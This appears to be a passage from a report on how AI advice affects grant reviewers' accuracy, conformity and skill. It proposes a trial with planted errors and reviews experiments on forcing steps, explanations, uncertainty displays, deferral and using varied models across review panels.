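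- **No AI.** Reviewers judge proposals alone.
- **One model.** All five see the same model's verdict and reasons.
- **Varied models.** Each of the five sees a different model's verdict and reasons.

| Stage | What reviewers do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the AI arrives** | Judge 40 standard proposals alone | Starting ability |
| **Six months of normal work** | Judge 50 test proposals among the real ones, giving a first verdict on a random half | Deference and conformity |
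| **The AI is removed** | Judge 40 new standard proposals alone, with a large bonus for accuracy on a random half | Skill loss and effort |
| **One month later, with no reviewing in between** | Judge 40 more alone, after a random half of the reviewers have practised on 20 others with feedback | Lasting loss and recovery |

Each reviewer with AI gets wrong advice on ten of the 50 test proposals. In the one-model group, all five members of a panel get it on the same ten. In the varied-models group, each member gets it on a different ten, so exactly one member gets wrong advice on each proposal. The two groups differ only in whether panel members get wrong advice on the same proposals.

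The effect on panels could be large. If each reviewer is right 75% of the time alone and adopts the AI's verdict half the time, she will be right 77.5% of the time in either AI group. But if the reviewers' own errors are independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time with one shared model, 90% without AI and 95% with varied models. The 95% figure is close to the best varied models could do. Real models share many of their mistakes, so a foundation that simply bought five of them would gain less.

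Researchers should use mistakes that models actually made, because a model told to argue for the wrong verdict may write more persuasive reasons than one that reached that verdict on its own.

The researchers use the proposals with a first verdict to measure appropriate reliance, as described earlier, and the rest to check whether asking for a first verdict changed how people used the advice. To measure conformity, they compare error correlation and majority accuracy between the two AI groups. They should repeat this comparison on the final unaided tests. If reviewers who shared a model still make the same mistakes, they may have learned them from the model. To measure skill loss, the researchers compare each AI group's change in unaided score with the change in the group without AI.

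Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 45 reviewers per group, assuming the same correlation as in the colonoscopy example and using the baseline as a predictor. If a fifth drop out, each group has to start with 57, which rounds up to 12 full panels. That makes 180 reviewers altogether, and more if members of a panel tend to improve or decline together. MIT Solve recruited 228 reviewers, but each worked for only about an hour, so several foundations would probably have to run the trial jointly. Even if the trial found no difference at all, it could only just rule out a loss of three percentage points.

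### Planting errors fairly

A seeded error on a proposal under review could lead to an applicant being denied a grant. Researchers should therefore use old or invented proposals, so that the test reviews don't affect funding. The Oxford study similarly used old, anonymous X-rays so that its participants' answers couldn't affect a patient. Researchers need the applicants' permission to use old proposals, and should leave out any that a reviewer might recognise.

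Before they agree to take part, reviewers deserve to know that some of the advice will be wrong, but not which advice. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so the trial would probably underestimate how often they follow bad advice in normal work. The foundation should also promise not to use individual results in appraisals, because otherwise reviewers would have a reason to override the AI just to look independent.

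Planted mistakes can also teach people something false. Vicente and Matute's participants, for example, picked up a bias from a simulated AI. Researchers should explain every planted mistake at the end, but may have to do so sooner if one could affect real decisions. Trattner argues that they shouldn't delay a necessary correction just to avoid influencing the final test. They should correct everyone at the same point and treat the correction as part of what the trial tests.

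### Deciding which verdicts were right

The trial needs 190 proposals with a reliable answer, but many verdicts are matters of opinion. The foundation could limit the trial to objective flaws, such as a missing prototype, but the trial could then miss the effect of written reasons, which at MIT Solve was clear only for subjective rejections.

A panel of experts who haven't seen the AI's verdicts could supply the correct answers. If nine experts were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared blind spots would lower that figure. It would be sensible to measure accuracy only on proposals where at least seven of the nine agree. For the rest, researchers can report whether the AI made reviewers stricter or their verdicts more alike, but not whether it made them wrong.

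Researchers can also write two versions of the same proposal, one with a serious weakness added, and give each reviewer one version at random. They then know which version is worse without having to know whether the original deserved a grant. If reviewers used to reject the weakened version much more often than the original and no longer do, they have become worse at noticing the weakness. This method can measure change in a group of reviewers but not in an individual, since each reviewer sees only one version.

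### Reviewers who leave

People who depend on the AI may be the least willing to take a long test without it. Suppose 20% of the AI users and 5% of the control group skip the final test, and they would have scored ten points below the others in their group. Their scores would have lowered the AI users' average by two points and the control group's by half a point, so the trial would understate the loss by 1.5 points.

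Exclusions can distort the result in the same way. In their first experiment, Liu, Christian and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People with AI could easily meet the second requirement by copying its answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members. The AI users then solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before anyone had AI and kept similar shares of both groups. The gap was six points instead of 17, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

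Some people stay in a study but contribute little data. Three of the seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI, so the results for that phase came mostly from the other four. In the grant reviewer study, the researchers should analyze everyone in their randomly assigned group, pay people enough to finish, and report how low the missing scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

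## Ways to keep reviewers' judgement independent

A foundation that wants its reviewers to think for themselves can change what happens before the AI's advice appears, what the advice contains, which proposals people decide on, or how it runs its panels. Nearly every option takes extra time. Some also make people ignore good advice, which in many experiments already causes more errors than following bad advice does.

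### Before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think about it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

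Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it had failed to recognise that ingredient. Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to replace.

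| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Meals the AI got wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people had lost to its advice. They also cut the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people probably benefited less from the good advice. The averages imply that with the forcing steps, people were right on about 67% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with about 72% when they saw the advice immediately. That five-point drop could be chance, but the AI got three times as many meals right as wrong, so a small drop on these meals could offset a larger gain on the others. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI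 that was right more than about 79% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). People also liked and trusted them slightly less, but either difference could be chance. The study is often cited for the finding that people dislike the designs that help them most, but it has firmer evidence of a correlation between liking and trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

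The mistakes in this experiment were easy to see, since anyone who looked at the photograph could notice that the AI's list of ingredients left out, say, the rice. Forcing a reviewer to look again at a proposal will help less if the AI's objection is that the project isn't good enough, because there is no such visible error to find. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). Buçinca and colleagues had reported a similar pattern, though it depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient to remove, by 21 and 17 points, but only people with a high need for cognition clearly got better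 at also choosing the best replacement.

Several reviewers at MIT Solve suggested forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. There is little evidence that this protects people. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who chose first did no better than those who had to wait for the AI's suggestion or click to see it, though fewer than 50 people on average tried each design. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment all gave a first answer, but the AI's reasons still misled them. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that junior specialists who had first made their own diagnosis occasionally dropped a correct one for a wrong suggestion.

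But a recorded first verdict is also useful in a way that doesn't depend on the reviewer's willpower. The foundation can keep the five first verdicts, which the AI did not influence, and count those as the votes, or at least look at them when the final votes are suspiciously unanimous. However, every reviewer then has to do the whole job before getting any help, so the AI no longer saves her time.

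De Jong doubts that forcing steps will keep working in everyday use. People learn to dismiss warnings they see often, and a reviewer could learn to type "seems weak" into the first-verdict box. An employer that counts decisions per hour has a reason to remove the step or buy a rival tool without it. De Jong also points out that withholding advice may help a novice develop her own reasoning but only annoy an expert who can already judge the advice critically. A reviewer who reflects only when the software prompts her may not have learned to do it on her own.

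### In the advice itself

A gentler approach is to give people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. De Jong et al. tested this in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further.

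That ranking makes sense for tasks where a full explanation is easy to check, like the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. When someone can add up the lengths along a path, hiding half of them only makes the check harder. The ranking might be different for a paragraph about a thin business plan, which persuades but gives the reader little to verify. These two studies don't show whether it would be.

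Another option is to show reviewers the underlying evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with an AI that was right on half of them. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict from the same page. One group got no explanation, one got reasons for the verdict, and one got an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

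Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got one. So written explanations replaced some of the reading, as people suspected at MIT Solve. But people used wrong verdicts about as often in all three groups (35.7% of the time on average), so reading less did no measurable harm. Some people said comparing the explanation with the documents helped them spot faults in the AI's reasoning.

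Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence kept the explanations from causing overreliance. They are possibly right, but all three groups had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without it. The more practical lesson is that evidence should be convenient to check. In earlier studies that they cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas nearly everyone in this experiment opened at least some of the documents. A foundation could replace the paragraph of reasons beside the AI's verdict with the relevant passages of the application. The AI would still choose those passages, however, so reviewers wouldn't be shown evidence it had missed, such as the prototype on page six.

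### Arguments for and against

In "evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the system sets out evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and the person decides. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, and warns that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple answer.

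Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the framework with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about someone, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that this person earned more than the median income. The error score in the table is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

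| What people saw | Error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 0.200 | 41 |
| **Recommendation** | 0.173 | 41 |
| **Evidence for and against** | 0.185 | 56 |
| **Recommendation and evidence** | 0.201 | 57 |
| **Evidence for and against, behind two buttons** | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is closest to Miller's proposal, in which people choose what to look at. It had the worst accuracy, though the differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Only 63% of the people in that group opened the evidence in every round. The test made it hard for any kind of AI help to show a benefit, because each person made just four estimates and the AI's own score of 0.178 was only slightly better than that of people working alone. Two-sided evidence did slow people down, by about 10 to 15 seconds on a 40-second task.

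Kornowicz describes an experiment by Le and colleagues that had the opposite result. When people classified house prices as low, medium or high, two-sided evidence improved their decisions without slowing them down. The task had six facts per case instead of 20, and some of the evidence was on the screen from the start. Either difference might explain the better result.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller examined how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. A recommendation alone lowered this threshold (c) by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be due to chance. Accuracy was about the same in all conditions, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision with evidence alone, compared with 28.9 seconds with a recommendation alone.

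Benk and Miller conclude that evidence alone leaves people's own standards intact. The contrast with explained recommendations is convincing, but 0.09 and 0.19 are not far apart when each has a standard error of 0.06. People also started with a very high threshold, so it isn't clear that lowering it was a mistake.

One finding suggests that leaving out the AI's recommendation helps people learn. Kornowicz reports a 2022 result by Gajos and Mamykina that people who got an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and also learned more. If that holds, leaving out the recommendation is one of the few changes to the advice that improves skill as well as the decision at hand.

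### Saying how sure the AI is

An AI's stated uncertainty should help people decide when to check its answers. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when it displayed high certainty and 47% of the time when it displayed low certainty. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels, so this 16-point difference was a response to a signal unrelated to the AI's accuracy. The researchers had expected written explanations of the uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but these made no significant difference.

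A foundation should therefore check that its AI is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence before showing that number to anyone. Even accurate numbers don't fully solve the problem. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw calibrated probabilities and still overrode confident, correct advice too often.

Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming In or Panning Out?* describes a pilot experiment on the timing of AI advice. Some evaluators see AI recommendations about novelty and feasibility at the same time, while others see them in stages. One of the two investigators, Lane, also worked on the MIT Solve study.

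### In the division of work

If people add little to the cases where the AI is confident, the AI could decide those cases alone and people could decide the rest without seeing its advice, so they couldn't overrely on it. Agarwal and colleagues' model predicted that this would raise fact-checking accuracy by only 1.3 points, a gain too small for their follow-up experiment to confirm.

Such predictions often assume that people behave the same when an AI declines to advise them as when there is no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read about nine patients with acute breathing failure and decided on three treatments, one for each common cause. They had no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, half of the clinicians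 saw all the AI's predictions, and the other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The figures cover only the predictions the system marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct treatment decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| **Needed treatments missed** | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| **Unneeded treatments given** | 40% | 55% | 41% |

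Withholding the AI's wrong advice, or deferring, stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the advice. They had all confirmed that a deferral didn't mean the AI thought the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that many still read it that way, or that the conditions the AI did mention came to mind more easily. Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed to cope better, but they were also more likely to be physicians, and this analysis was exploratory.

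The patients assessed without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the drop from 62%. A real system would also be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold. The researchers used the true diagnoses to find the wrong predictions, but a real system could only use its confidence scores, so it would still show wrong predictions with high scores.

Showing people only part of the advice may cause the trouble. A reviewer who sees that the AI has concerns about three criteria and no comment on the other two may assume that those two are fine. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues, in which people doing a conservation task saw either all of the AI's advice on a case or none of it. In that experiment, withholding advice did reduce the harm from the AI's mistakes. Sending whole proposals to a foundation's reviewers without any AI verdict would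 be closer to that design.

Suppose a foundation gets 1,000 proposals. The AI is right on 98% of the 700 it rates as clear and 65% of the other 300, which makes 881 correct decisions. If reviewers decide the 300 instead and get 75% right, the total rises to 911. But if knowing that the AI left a proposal to them lowers their accuracy by seven points, as it may have done for the clinicians, the total is 890, and the gain over using the AI alone falls from 30 correct decisions to 9.

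This division of work also changes what reviewers practise. They judge 300 proposals without help, which is better for their skills than agreeing with a machine 1,000 times. But all 300 are difficult, so reviewers no longer see the ordinary proposals that taught them what a good one looks like. A newcomer would start with the hardest cases. Bainbridge's operators were similarly left with the tasks the designer couldn't automate. No one now checks the clear proposals, so the AI's 14 mistakes on them reach applicants.

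A partial solution is to mix a random tenth of the clear proposals in with the difficult ones, without marking them. Reviewers would see 70 clear proposals, including, on average, between one and two of the AI's 14 mistakes. Reviewers will probably make more mistakes than the AI on the clear proposals, so a disagreement should lead to a second look instead of automatically overturning the AI's decision.

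### Across the organisation

To keep all five reviewers from reading the same bad advice, the foundation has to vary what they see, because the changes to a single reviewer's screen don't prevent this. In the earlier example of five reviewers who follow an AI 80% of the time, the panel was right 85.3% of the time when all five saw the same advice and 89.6% when none did. It is right 91.3% of the time if only one reviewer sees the advice, and 90.5% if two do. The foundation would pay for fewer AI licences and get better decisions, though the reviewers without AI would work more slowly.

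Giving each reviewer a different model would bring the panel's accuracy to 96.3% if the models' errors were unrelated, but Kohli measured an error correlation of 0.39. If five models had that correlation, and it came from a small set of proposals that all five misjudged, the panel would be right about 92% of the time. That is still well above 85.3%, provided that the other four models are as accurate as the first. These estimates come from arithmetic and measurements of models, so a foundation that adopts this remedy should compare panels with shared and varied advice before relying on the figures.

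Another proposal is to audit reviewers' overrides of the AI. Auditing only overrides would probably reduce them, because it makes disagreeing with the AI more trouble. The foundation should also sample an equal number of decisions in which the reviewer followed the AI, and give both kinds to a fresh reviewer who sees neither the AI's verdict nor the first reviewer's. If the foundation can afford it, it could also fund a few rejected proposals at random. In the earlier funding example, 11 of the 50 rejected proposals would have succeeded, so funding five of them would reveal about one success on average. That is expensive, but the foundation has no other direct way to learn how rejected projects would have done.

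Scheduled practice without AI is meant to maintain reviewers' skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes testing it by giving extra practice to randomly chosen people. The accountants' experience suggests that some practice would help, but how much is unclear. The Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies without AI. If AI lowered their detection rate by weakening their attention, more of the same practice might not have prevented the drop.

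Practice probably works better with feedback, which live proposals rarely provide. Reviewers can get it by practising on old proposals with known results, where their mistakes don't harm applicants. Reviewing 40 of these a year at 20 minutes each would take about 13 hours.

### What each remedy leaves alone

| Remedy | Overreliance in one decision | Shared error | Skill loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
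| **First verdict or other forcing step** | Less in some tests, no change in others | Less if the foundation counts first verdicts | First verdicts give practice | Tested, mostly in single sessions |
| **Partial explanation** | Less than with none, more than with a full one | Unchanged | Unknown | Tested in two studies |
| **Evidence beside the verdict** | Unclear | Unchanged | Unknown | Tested, but without a group that lacked evidence |
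| **Evidence without a recommendation** | No verdict to follow, but mixed effects on accuracy | Remains if all see the same selection | May help learning | Tested, with mixed results |
| **Stated uncertainty** | Less if the figures are accurate | Unchanged if all see the same figure | Unknown | Tested, with mixed results |
| **AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest unadvised** | None, as people see no advice | Total on clear cases, less on the rest | More unaided work, but no ordinary cases | Partly tested |
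| **Different models, or no AI for some** | Unchanged for those with AI | Less | Helps only those without AI | Proposed, with supporting calculations |
| **Audits of overrides and agreements** | May fall if reviewers get the results | Detected if auditors work without the AI | Unchanged | Proposed |
| **Practice without AI** | Little change | Little change | Probably less | Proposed |

A remedy for one problem can leave another in place. A foundation could greatly reduce its five reviewers' shared errors by giving them five different models, but each reviewer might still stop reading applications and slowly lose the ability to judge them. Regular practice could keep reviewers highly skilled, but they might still accept a bad verdict at the end of a long day because checking it would take 20 minutes. Remedies can also work against each other. If the foundation lets the AI decide the clear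 cases, reviewers can't overrely on it there, but one model then decides all of those cases, and no panel can outvote its mistakes.
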